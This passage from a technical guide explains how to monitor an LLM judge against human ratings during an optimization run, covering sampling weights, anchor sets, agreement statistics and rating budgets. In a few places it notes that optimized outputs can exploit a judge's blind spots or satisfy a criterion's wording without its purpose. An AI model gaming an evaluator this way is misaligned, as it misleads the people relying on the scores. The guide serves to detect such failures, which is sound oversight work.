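Mixing these rules makes the plain average of the ratings misleading. As Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, explain, the chance that a person rates an output depends on its judge score, and the judge score is related to the human rating. The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting. Before any rating takes place, the operator assigns each output a probability of selection, draws the sample at random with those probabilities, and divides each rating by its output's probability:

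estimated average = (1 / N) × sum over rated outputs of (rating / selection probability)

where N is the number of outputs in the round.

Suppose a round has 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are new passes. People would accept 40% of the new passes and 85% of the rest, or 80.5% overall. The operator has people rate 50 of the new passes (one in two) and 50 of the other 900 outputs (one in 18). The plain average of the 100 ratings will be about 62.5%, well below the true rate. With the weights, each rated new pass counts as 2 outputs and each of the others counts as 18, and the estimate is 80.5%.

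The correction works only if every output had some chance of being selected. If people rate only the top-scored outputs, no weighting can recover the average rating of the rest. The operator must also know each output's selection probability. Someone who browses the outputs and picks suspicious ones may find useful examples, but those ratings can't be used to estimate an overall average. Gao and Hu's method gives every item a minimum selection probability. It samples uniformly until it has at least 30 human labels, then uses the labels to choose which items to sample next.

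Small probabilities also make the estimate noisy. In the example, changing one rating among the 900 moves the overall figure by 1.8 points, while changing one among the new passes moves it by 0.2. The judge's scores on unrated outputs can reduce this noise. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) ranks models by comparing them in pairs, and sets a separate weight on the judge's predictions for each pair. The method can rely on the judge for pairs that people have rarely compared, and give the judge little weight where its predictions are poor.

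The statistical guarantees in Gao and Hu's paper assume that all items come from one fixed population. An optimization run breaks that assumption every time it moves to a new set of candidates. Weighting works within one round because the outputs are a fixed pool, but an average over ratings from ten rounds would not describe any single round.

Another approach chooses texts so that the sample reproduces the relationship between judge and human scores, rather than the average rating. *Metric Match* (2026) does this by using labels from an ensemble of other models to guide which texts people annotate. The approach may suit a fixed dataset better than an optimization run. In Zhou's experiment, many of the wrong answers that fooled the training judge also fooled models from other families, and labels from an ensemble with the same blind spot would give no reason to choose those answers for human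 rating.

For most operators, a simple design is probably enough. They can divide each round into new passes, other passes and fails, have people rate a random sample of each, and weight the three average ratings by group size.

### Fresh samples and an anchor set

The samples described so far are fresh samples, drawn from the run's current output. An anchor set is a fixed collection of items with human ratings, which the judge rescores at intervals. Li argues that because the items and ratings never change, changes in the run's candidates cannot affect the gap between the judge's scores and the ratings, so if the gap moves by more than chance allows, the judge has changed.

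Anchors are cheap because people rate them only once. At the prices Li reports, rescoring 200 anchors with a strong judge costs about 31 cents, so an operator could rescore them every round. Li applies a sequential test to the gap, which allows repeated checks without inflating the false-alarm rate.

The operator should compare individual anchor scores as well as the average. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with a newer version, the average score on each criterion moved by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two versions gave the same score on only 63% to 84% of items, depending on the criterion. Such changes can alter which candidate wins an optimization run even if the average barely moves.

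An anchor set can't reveal candidates moving into the judge's blind spots. Zhou's frozen judge would have scored every anchor as before, apart from random variation, even as it accepted more of the new wrong answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) overlooks this limit. It proposes to measure shifts in a rubric criterion's meaning during training by how consistently the judge applies the criterion to a fixed set of reference responses. Two of the causes it lists for such shifts are changes in the mix of responses and models learning to satisfy a criterion's wording but not its purpose. Both affect new responses but not the reference set.

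A run therefore needs both kinds of sample, and reading them together narrows down the cause of a problem:

| Judge's scores on anchors | Agreement on fresh samples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No sign of a problem |
| Steady | Falls | Candidates have moved to outputs that the judge misjudges, or the raters have changed their standards |
| Change | Falls | The judge has changed, and the candidates may have moved too |
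| Change | Steady | The judge has changed, but not yet on the kinds of output that the run now produces |

Anchors from the first round gradually become less useful. By round ten the candidates may look quite different, and a judge update could affect how the judge scores the new kind of output but not the old kind. The operator can keep the set relevant by adding some newly rated outputs at each check while keeping the original items for comparison. Li also recommends refreshing the anchors periodically because people's standard of quality may change.

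The operator also has to keep the anchors out of the judge's prompt. If they serve as worked examples, the judge will agree with them even if it rates other items poorly. The mistake is easy to make because systems that use language-model judges rarely separate the data for aligning a judge from the data for validating it, as Arawjo (2026) observes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*.

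### How people should rate the sample

Raters should use the judge's criteria, since otherwise a disagreement may come from the instructions rather than the judge. But ratings based only on those criteria will share any flaws in them. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained model's answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. Training had made the answers more complete but less concise, relevant and accurate, and about 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain. A rating form can therefore ask for a score on each criterion and a separate overall rating that does not depend on the rubric.

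Raters should not see the judge's score or the round number. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, the annotator compared each predicted label with their own judgment. If the label was visible before the annotator decided, it may have raised the 95.6% agreement. Language models appear to be influenced in the same way. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave judges an earlier failing score along with the answer, and concluded that prior scores compromise the independence of an evaluation. Those judges also saw an attempt number, so the score may not explain the whole effect. It is safest to withhold the run's history from both the raters and the judge.

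Raters should not see successive versions of the same output, because they would compare the versions instead of judging each one on its own. Pan and colleagues followed this rule in the essay experiment, but the rice-farming study did not. To compare candidates, the operator can have a different rater score each answer, or have one rater compare two answers directly, in random order, as a separate task.

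Random order within a batch matters because raters' standards change as they work. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied a stylistic habit in research papers. One annotator marked 5.6% of the items from a group of recent papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a second batch, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, the shift affected every group of papers alike, so comparisons between groups were more reliable than the absolute rates.

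Periodic checks lose that protection, since each check is a new batch on a new day. A shift like this between round 5 and round 10 would look like a change in the candidates. To detect it, the operator can mix some unmarked outputs from earlier checks into each new batch and have the same people rate them again. If the ratings of these repeats have moved, some of the apparent change comes from the raters.

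Repeats also show how consistent each rater is. The two annotators in the same study gave the same label again on 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats (76% and 84%), so not every disagreement between a rater and the judge is the judge's error. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive raters.

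### When the raters' own criteria change

Some of the change in how raters grade comes from learning rather than noise. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers use a tool that builds automatic checks from human grades. In the standard task, a model tried to pick out well-known people and things from tweets and describe each one, and the developers graded each output as good or bad. The researchers found that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading, which they call criteria drift.

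The drift took two forms. Developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Five of the nine did both. Two developers at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Some developers went back and changed earlier grades, while one twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with previous grades.

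These were developers writing their own criteria in sessions of up to 40 minutes, and trained raters with a settled rubric would probably drift less. But any rater has more reason to drift during an optimization run than on a fixed dataset, because each round can produce a kind of output that nobody anticipated when writing the rubric. Shankar and colleagues suggest that people may need to grade again or rethink their criteria whenever the outputs change.

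If raters must keep to the original criteria, they may have to accept an output with an obvious new fault, and the judge will still pass the check. If they can adjust their standards freely, a fall in agreement between round 2 and round 8 might mean only that the raters became stricter. A reasonable compromise is to have raters apply the original criteria throughout and record any new fault in a separate field. When the same fault keeps appearing, the operator can write a new criterion, have people rate a sample of earlier outputs under it, and only then compare rounds. The anchors also need new ratings under the revised criteria, because their old ratings no longer represent what people want.

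The operator should also not tell raters what earlier checks found. If they hear that round 6 was full of stock preambles, they will look for preambles in round 8, and the two checks will no longer measure the same thing.

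## Measuring agreement between judge and raters

Each check produces two scores for every sampled output, one from the judge and one from human raters. To track agreement over a run, the operator must summarize these scores in a few statistics and compare them with earlier checks. Several common statistics change as the candidates improve, even if the judge's error rates stay the same, so an operator who relies on the wrong one may stop a run that is going well or miss one that is failing.

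### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and the raters give the same verdict. It looks high whenever both pass almost everything. Two careless graders who each pass 95% of outputs at random will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each gave random verdicts at its own pass rate. It equals the product of the two pass rates plus the product of the two fail rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

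Suppose the judge and the raters agree on 85% of outputs. If each passes half of the outputs, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If each passes 85%, chance agreement is 74.5% and kappa is about 0.41. A successful run raises the pass rate, so kappa can fall even if the judge has not become worse.

However, only part of that fall is harmless. The table lists the judge's two kinds of error separately. The false-pass rate is the share of rater-rejected outputs that the judge accepts, and the false-fail rate is the share of rater-accepted outputs that the judge rejects.

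| | Early round | Later round, same error rates | Later round, more lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' pass rate | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Judge's pass rate | 50% | 74.5% | 85% |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| False-pass rate | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| False-fail rate | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% | 71% |

In the middle column, only the candidates have changed, yet kappa falls by 0.16. In the last column, the judge accepts half of the bad outputs, but raw agreement doesn't reflect this.

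The pass-rate effect can be large. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, two sets of ratings matched exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than a point. But weighted kappa, a version of kappa for graded scores, was −0.11 because almost all the ratings fell in one category.

Researchers disagree about how to measure agreement when labels are skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets were skewed by design, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) calls chance-corrected statistics essential, because judges that label nearly everything "safe" have high raw agreement without being reliable.

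The alternatives do not solve the problem for an optimization run. For pass-or-fail verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it equals 0.70 in all three columns of the table. AC1's estimate of chance agreement shrinks as verdicts become lopsided. Its values are 0.70, 0.78 and 0.80, and the highest belongs to the judge that accepts half of the bad outputs.

The two error rates are more informative. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the judge's accuracy on good outputs with its accuracy on bad ones. This average doesn't depend on the mix of good and bad outputs, and in the table it stays at 85% until the judge really changes. Their argument starts from how a judge distorts a pass rate:

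judged pass rate = (1 − false-fail rate) × P + false-pass rate × (1 − P)

where P is the raters' pass rate. If P rises and the error rates stay fixed, the judged rate rises by the real gain multiplied by (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate), a factor known as Youden's J. A judge that accepts 96% of valid outputs and catches 25% of invalid ones, roughly what Jain and colleagues found, has a J of 0.21. It would report a real 10-point gain as about 2 points.

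Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75.2% of them, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked the models under test, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement and 61.7% for the F1 score.

An operator should still record the two error rates separately, because a rise in false passes and an equal fall in false fails leave balanced accuracy unchanged. False passes are the greater danger in a run because selection favors them, and they are also the more common error in at least one field. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for agents that operate computers, found three false passes for every false fail, and about two for the strongest judges.

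*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates by counting its errors in a small human-labeled set. The counts can be very small. If people reject 15 of 100 sampled outputs, each of those 15 moves the false-pass rate by almost 7 percentage points. If the sample is drawn separately from the judge's passes and fails, the counts also need the group weights described earlier to estimate the error rates correctly.

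### Level and order

When the judge gives scores on a scale, it can be wrong about how good the outputs are (level) or about which are better (order). *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives an example in which a worker with paralegal experience rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 9, where 7 or more is acceptable. A judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The worker accepts three and the judge accepts none, but they rank the summaries identically.

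Three statistics describe such a pair of score lists:

- The mean score gap is the judge's average minus the raters' average, here −4.
- Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Here it is 1, and so is the correlation between the scores themselves.
- Lin's concordance correlation is 1 only if the two lists are identical:

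concordance = 2 × r × s_J × s_H / (s_J² + s_H² + gap²)

Here r is the Pearson correlation, s_J and s_H are the standard deviations of the judge's and the raters' scores, and gap is the difference between their mean scores. The formula gives 0.20 for the case summaries. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) uses the same formula as a close approximation to quadratic-weighted kappa, the usual statistic for essay scores. That statistic penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size.

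Concordance is not enough on its own to diagnose a problem with the judge. It falls when the level, spread or order of the judge's scores goes wrong, but it doesn't show which, so it is better to report the components. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, reports correlations, average absolute error and kappa at the pass mark for this reason. A judge that is uniformly too strict can correlate well with human graders and still fail many answers that they would pass.

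Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings by people who had worked in the relevant occupations. The workers found 61.1% of the AI responses acceptable, while the judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%. Two judges that ordered pairs of responses equally well still differed by 4.4 points in their average score on the nine-point scale. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average but accepted 78.4% of the responses, because its scores clustered near the threshold. Each response had only one worker rating, so readers can't tell from the audit whether the worker or the judge was wrong in a particular case.

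Rankings are often more stable than absolute scores. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), changing the threshold shifted absolute scores but barely changed how the metrics ranked, though the study compared averages rather than individual conversations. In the rice-advice study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the judges likewise preserved much of the crop scientists' ranking but did not match the level of their scores.

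If a run keeps the candidate with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters, so a judge that is 4 points too harsh on every candidate makes the same choices as it would without that bias. Absolute scores matter when the run accepts anything above a fixed score, stops at a target score, or reports the winner's score as its quality. Harshness that varies from one candidate to another also matters, since it can change their order.

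### The order that selection depends on

A judge has to order competing candidates correctly, not just answers across a whole dataset. In Landesberg's experiment with 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but 0.27 among the four answers to the same prompt. The answers came from Llama models of two sizes, and two of the four came from the same model with the same instructions. The reference scores came with the released data, and Landesberg took them as given, so the main results measure agreement with those scores, not with ratings that people gave for the study. Some smaller experiments used the correctness of math answers or labels from GPT-5.2 as the reference.

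The within-prompt correlation uses only each answer's deviation from the average for its prompt:

within-prompt correlation = correlation between (judge score − judge's average for the prompt) and (reference score − reference average for the prompt)

This leaves out the differences between prompts, which made up about 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. To measure the practical cost, Landesberg defines recovery:

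recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice)

Each term is an average over prompts. GPT-5 had a recovery of 21% and chose the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores and tied on 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied on 16%. Landesberg then had the judge compare the two answers directly on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery when choosing the better of two answers rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately bad, which made the task easier for both methods.

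Direct comparison did worse than ordinary scoring in a stricter test, in which the judge compared all six pairs among four answers. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% for direct comparison and 26.2% for ordinary scoring. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. Direct comparison also used at least twice as many tokens with both judges. An operator should therefore try both formats on the run's own candidates.

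Ties can also distort the agreement statistic. Lyu and Thompson give a judge 1 point for ordering a pair as the worker did, 0 for reversing it and 0.5 for a tie. One of their judges, Llama-3.3-70B, was right on 63.1% of the pairs it ordered, but it ordered only 5.1% of them. With ties counted, its accuracy was 50.7%, about chance. Ties can occur even when candidates differ in quality. In Kim's table-recognition experiment, the judge tied on 24% to 42% of pairs whose true quality differed by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its rankings also changed when it scored the same outputs again, so it is worth having the judge score each check's sample twice to see how much of its disagreement with raters is noise.

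Correlation also depends on how much the candidates differ. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparison, the global correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 with the same judge. As a run's candidates converge, the correlation can fall, which follows from the variance formula of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Unlike a fall in kappa that comes only from the pass rate, this fall matters in practice, because the judge is less able to choose among the remaining candidates. To check whether the judge has instead become less accurate, the operator can record the standard deviation of the difference between judge and human scores. If it stays steady while the correlation falls, the candidates have converged, and better judge scores or more test questions would help more than a new correction.

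Landesberg gives rough targets for choosing the best of four answers. A within-prompt correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a recovery of about 25%, 0.42 to 50%, and 0.76 to 75%. These figures come from one dataset and a single round of selection with a fixed judge, so they describe the judge before a run optimizes against it.

Prompt optimization needs one more statistic, because it usually compares average scores over many questions instead of choosing one answer per question. Random errors in single scores largely cancel in those averages, but a bias toward one candidate's style does not. If the judge and the raters have both scored an old and a new prompt on the same questions, the operator can compute:

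overstated gain = (judge's average for new − judge's average for old) − (raters' average for new − raters' average for old)

If the judge's average rises from 70 to 78 and the raters' average rises from 60 to 63, the judge has overstated the gain by 5 points, although both agree that the new prompt is better. Constant harshness cancels out of this figure, but a growing preference for some feature of the candidates does not. A good within-prompt correlation cannot replace this comparison. When Lyu and Thompson changed how one fine-tuned judge received responses and examples, its correlation with individual ratings rose from 0.214 to 0.263, but its correlation with the workers' averages by task fell from 0.215 to 0.096.

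### The ceiling set by disagreement between people

People disagree with each other, so a perfect judge would not agree perfectly with their ratings. Uto works out the limits by treating each rating as a true score plus random error. The reliability of one rater, R1, is the share of the variance in that rater's scores that comes from true scores. The average of two raters has a higher reliability, R2 = 2 × R1 / (1 + R1). The model then gives three correlations:

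- between two raters: R1
- between the two-rater average and a judge as accurate as one rater: √(R1 × R2)
- between the two-rater average and a perfect judge: √R2

Suppose raters are equally reliable, their errors are independent, and any two of them correlate at 0.60. A single rater would then correlate at 0.67 with the average of two others, and a perfect judge would correlate at 0.87 with that average. A judge that correlates at 0.64 with the average would appear to exceed the human figure of 0.60, but it would be less accurate than a single rater.

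Comparing a judge with the average of several raters can make it seem to agree with humans more than they agree with each other. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On one fairly objective criterion, the judges correlated at 0.519 with the average of the three raters, while individual raters correlated at 0.474 with each other. The judges' correlation with individual raters, which is the comparable figure, was only 0.418. On two subjective criteria, the judges reached 58% and 66% of the human level, even though they agreed with each other about as much as people did. Agreement between judges therefore can't replace agreement between humans as the ceiling. For a fair comparison, the operator can hold out one rater and compare both the judge and that rater with the average of the others.

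Unreliable ratings can also make a poor judge look better than it is. *Beyond correlation* (2024) found that judges appeared to match or exceed human agreement on items where people disagreed, but fell well short of it where people nearly all agreed. Even random labels could look good when enough of the human labels were uncertain. Measuring agreement separately on outputs where the raters were unanimous shows whether the judge fails on clear cases.

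The ceiling can change during a run. If R1 starts at 0.60 and the standard deviation of true quality halves, two equally careful raters will correlate at only 0.27. Each check therefore needs some outputs with two independent ratings. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which labeled rule violations in model responses, the judge agreed with people on 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). If a later check found 80% agreement between the judge and people and 82% among people, the outputs would probably have become harder to rate. If it found 80% and 89%, the problem would more likely be the judge.

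Rater mistakes can also make a judge's false-pass rate seem to rise. Suppose the judge's true error rates are both 15% and raters get 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction, independently of the judge. When half the outputs are good, the measured false-pass rate is 18.5%. When 85% are good, it is 31%, because nearly a quarter of the outputs that raters reject are good ones rejected by mistake. If a second rater rechecks every output the first rater rejected, without seeing the earlier verdicts, and the operator counts only those both raters reject, the 31% falls to 16%. Rechecking only the outputs on which the judge and the first rater disagreed would bias the result in the judge's favor.

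### Fixing the tolerated drop before the run

With half a dozen statistics available, an operator who chooses among them after seeing the results can usually find one that still looks acceptable, or one that looks alarming. It is better to decide in advance which statistic will trigger action and at what size of change, and to use the others only for diagnosis.

The conventional labels for kappa, such as "substantial" above 0.6 and "almost perfect" above 0.8, are a poor source of thresholds. Arawjo found in simulations that these labels don't make judge scores safe to analyze. For several statistics on graded scores, tests run directly on the judge's scores gave the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias looks significant. An estimate of quality needs correcting for the judge's bias however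 high the agreement is.

Disagreement among human raters gives a more principled yardstick. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test in which at least three people label 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the judge matches the others as well as that person did, allowing the judge a margin for its lower cost. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

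Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed the requirement that the same people label every item. Their test replaces one human label per item with the judge's and measures how much the panel's agreement falls. The tolerated loss depends on how much people disagree:

tolerated loss = c × (1 − human agreement)

This formula applies to the panel size used to calibrate c, and the allowance is smaller for larger panels. Omar and colleagues set c at 0.1, so the judge may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If human agreement is 0.70, the panel's agreement may fall to 0.67, and if human agreement is 0.40, it may fall to 0.34. About 100 items were often enough. Under the default prompt, judges passed in only 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, so an operator shouldn't assume that a judge meets this standard even before the run begins.

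Both tests ask whether a judge can replace a person on a fixed dataset. They don't determine how much worse it may become during a run. For that, the operator can work backward from the smallest gain worth acting on. By the formula for the judged pass rate, a rise in false passes creates an apparent gain of:

false gain = rise in false-pass rate × share of outputs that raters reject

If raters reject 40% of outputs, a 10-point rise in the false-pass rate adds 4 points to the judged pass rate without any real improvement. An operator who would adopt a new prompt for a 4-point gain has to act before the false-pass rate rises that far. Later in the run, when raters reject only 15%, the same rise adds 1.5 points. The limit should therefore apply to the false gain in the pass rate rather than to the false-pass rate. For graded scores, it should apply to the amount by which the judge overstates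 the gain.

The operator can set the baseline and the limit in this order:

1. Have at least two people rate a sample of first-round candidates under the run's own criteria, and measure agreement both between the people and between each person and the judge.
2. Choose the trigger that fits how the run uses scores. This would be false gain for pass-or-fail verdicts, overstated gain for average scores, or within-question order for choosing single answers.
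3. Set the limit below the smallest gain that would change a decision.
4. Write down the limit, the statistic and the action that will follow, and keep them fixed unless the rating criteria change.

Before settling on a limit, the operator has to compare it with the precision of a check, because a limit of 2 points is useless if the ratings can only detect a change of 10.

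## How many ratings each check needs

How small a drop a check can detect depends mainly on how many outputs people rate. The calculations below assume a random sample of the round's outputs.

### Plain proportions

The agreement rate is a proportion, and its usual 95% interval is:

observed share ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the judge and the raters agree on 85% of outputs, 50 ratings give a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points, 100 give ±7, and 200 give ±5. Halving the width takes four times as many ratings.

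The formula fails for small samples and for shares near 0 or 100%. If the judge and the raters agree on 17 of 20 outputs, the formula gives a range of 69% to 101%. The Wilson score interval, which Arawjo recommends for proportions in small samples, gives 64% to 95%.

An interval shows how precise one check is. To plan for detecting a drop, the operator also has to choose a false-alarm rate and the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a real drop of a given size. Suppose that agreement falls from 85% to 75% and the operator wants 80% power. If the test compares one check with a fixed threshold of 85%, looks only for falls, and allows 5% false alarms, then:

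n = (1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25))² / 0.10²
 = (0.587 + 0.365)² / 0.01 ≈ 91

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve with 5% and 20% of the area above them.

This calculation treats the 85% as exact. Usually it comes from an earlier check and has its own sampling error, so the operator is comparing two estimates. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for two equal samples. Without any help from the judge's scores, it becomes the classical one:

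n per check = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 247

The constant 1.96 is for a two-sided test, which would also detect a rise. A one-sided test needs about 195 ratings per check. A larger baseline also reduces the number of ratings each later check needs, since every later check reuses it. With 400 ratings in the first round, each later check needs about 200 for the two-sided test.

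The number of ratings depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Agreement falls from 85% to | Ratings, against a fixed threshold (one-sided 5%) | Ratings per check, comparing two checks (two-sided 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 340 | 900 |
| 75% | 90 | 250 |
| 70% | 42 | 120 |
| 65% | 25 | 70 |

Two checks of 100 ratings each can reliably detect a fall of about 16 points but would miss a 10-point fall more than half the time. Testing at every check also raises the chance of a false alarm during the run above 5%, so a run with many checks needs a stricter test.

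False passes are harder to measure because human raters reject few of the outputs in a sample. If they reject 15 of 100, a false-pass rate of 30% has an interval of ±23 points. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points takes 81 rejected outputs, or about 540 ratings. Measuring false passes as a share of all outputs avoids the small denominator, but the changes to detect are then small too. A rise from 4.5% to 8.5% of all outputs adds 4 spurious points to the judged pass rate, and detecting it takes about 600 ratings per check.

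Few operators will pay for that many ratings, which is a strong reason to rate newly accepted outputs separately. If 10% of newly accepted outputs were false passes at an early check and 40% are now, rating about 30 of them at each check is enough to detect the change.

For graded scores, the operator can compute how much the judge overstates the gain on each question and use the standard deviation of those values to work out how many questions are needed. If it is 20 points on a 100-point scale, detecting an average overstatement of 5 points takes (1.96 + 0.842)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 126 questions. People have to rate both the old and the new prompt's answers to each question, for a total of 252 ratings.

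### Many outputs or many raters

With a fixed number of ratings, the operator can have one person rate each output or have several people rate fewer outputs. The variance of the average human rating is:

variance = between-item variance / n + rater variance / (n × r)

Here n is the number of outputs and r is the number of ratings per output. With B ratings in total, n = B / r, and the formula becomes (r × between-item variance + rater variance) / B. This grows with r, so one rating per output is always best for estimating an average.

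Suppose 60% of the variance in single ratings comes from real differences between outputs and 40% from the raters. Rating 50 outputs twice then gives the same precision as rating about 62 outputs once, but takes 100 ratings instead of 62.

Experiments on annotation budgets also support rating more items rather than collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that human evaluations with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than evaluations with two ratings on half as many documents. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading a budget over many items did better than concentrating it on a few at all 15 budget settings. In the paper's three collections of annotated data, a second extra label on an item improved predictions only a third to two fifths as much as the first.

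Other studies favor more raters per item, but for a different purpose. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the best split between items and ratings per item depended on the metric used to compare two models against human judgments. Mean absolute error favored more ratings per item, while counting the items on which each model came closer favored more items. A metric that compares a model with the spread of human opinion on each item needs enough raters to show that spread. A check on a judge mostly needs averages, for which one rating per output is the better default.

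The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent, which is rarely true when the same few people rate everything. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring this. They built two simulated models from real human ratings and randomly changed 30% of one model's responses. On social media comments that raters had labeled in batches of 20, detecting the difference in accuracy took 500 ratings with a test that ignored the batches and 2,500 with one that accounted for them.

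A lenient rater scores every output higher, and rating more outputs won't average this out. If raters' leniency varies with a standard deviation of 5 points and two raters give all the ratings, the average has a standard error of at least 3.5 points. Using the same raters at every check cancels steady differences in leniency, but not changes in their standards.

Several answers to one question are also less informative than the same number of answers to different questions. Landesberg's reference scores suggest that about three quarters of the variation lies between questions. If human ratings behave the same way, 100 ratings spread over four answers to each of 25 questions are about as informative as 31 ratings on separate questions. Comparing two prompts on the same questions would then need only about a quarter of the ratings that separate sets of questions would require, because differences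 in question difficulty cancel out.

Double-rating some outputs at each check gives only a rough estimate of how often people agree with each other. With 30 double-rated outputs and 85% agreement, the confidence interval is ±13 points, which is too wide to reveal a modest change between two checks. Pooling several checks gives a steadier estimate of the ceiling.

### Combining judge scores with human ratings

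Human ratings are few, and judge scores are plentiful but biased. A corrected estimate uses the ratings to measure the judge's bias and then removes it from the average of all the judge's scores. For example:

1. The judge scores all 2,000 outputs in a round and passes 80% of them.
2. People rate a random sample of 100. The judge passed 82 of these, and people pass 70.
3. On this sample, the judge's pass rate is therefore 12 points too high.
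4. Subtracting 12 from 80 gives a corrected pass rate of 68%.

The corrected figure is below the raters' 70% because the sample happened to contain slightly more judge passes than the whole round.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this method under that name. It tested the method on several real tasks. On each one, an interval that used machine predictions without allowing for their errors missed the true value.

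The correction doesn't always improve on the human ratings alone. Its variance is:

variance = Var(judge score) / N + Var(judge score − human rating) / n

where N is the number of judged outputs and n the number that people rated. Suppose that the 100 rated outputs include 16 false passes and 4 false fails. The corrected estimate then has an interval of ±8.6 points, compared with ±9.0 for the ratings alone. The judge's random errors cancel out most of what its extra scores contribute.

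A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

corrected estimate = raters' average + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on rated outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is approximately the covariance of judge scores and human ratings divided by the variance of the judge scores. In the example, λ is 0.58, which gives an estimate of 68.8% with an interval of ±7.9 points. Without the judge, it would take about 129 human ratings to get the same precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for pass-or-fail verdicts, the weighted version is as precise as any such estimate can be in large samples.

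The correction does not remove the advantage a winner gets from being selected on the same questions, so it is safer to estimate the winner's quality on questions the run didn't use for selection.

### How much the judge can save

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026; not the Kim who wrote the table-recognition study) treats the problem as one of missing data. The judge scores every output, but most outputs have no human rating. Kim uses a doubly robust estimator, which remains valid if either the model predicting the missing ratings or the probabilities of selecting outputs for human rating are right. Since the operator sets those probabilities, a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

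For uniform random sampling, Kim's formula simplifies to:

1 / n* = (1 / N) × [1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 − R²)]

- n* is the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without the judge.
- N is the number of outputs that the judge scores.
- π is the share of those outputs that people rate.
- R² is the squared correlation between human ratings and the ratings predicted from judge scores.

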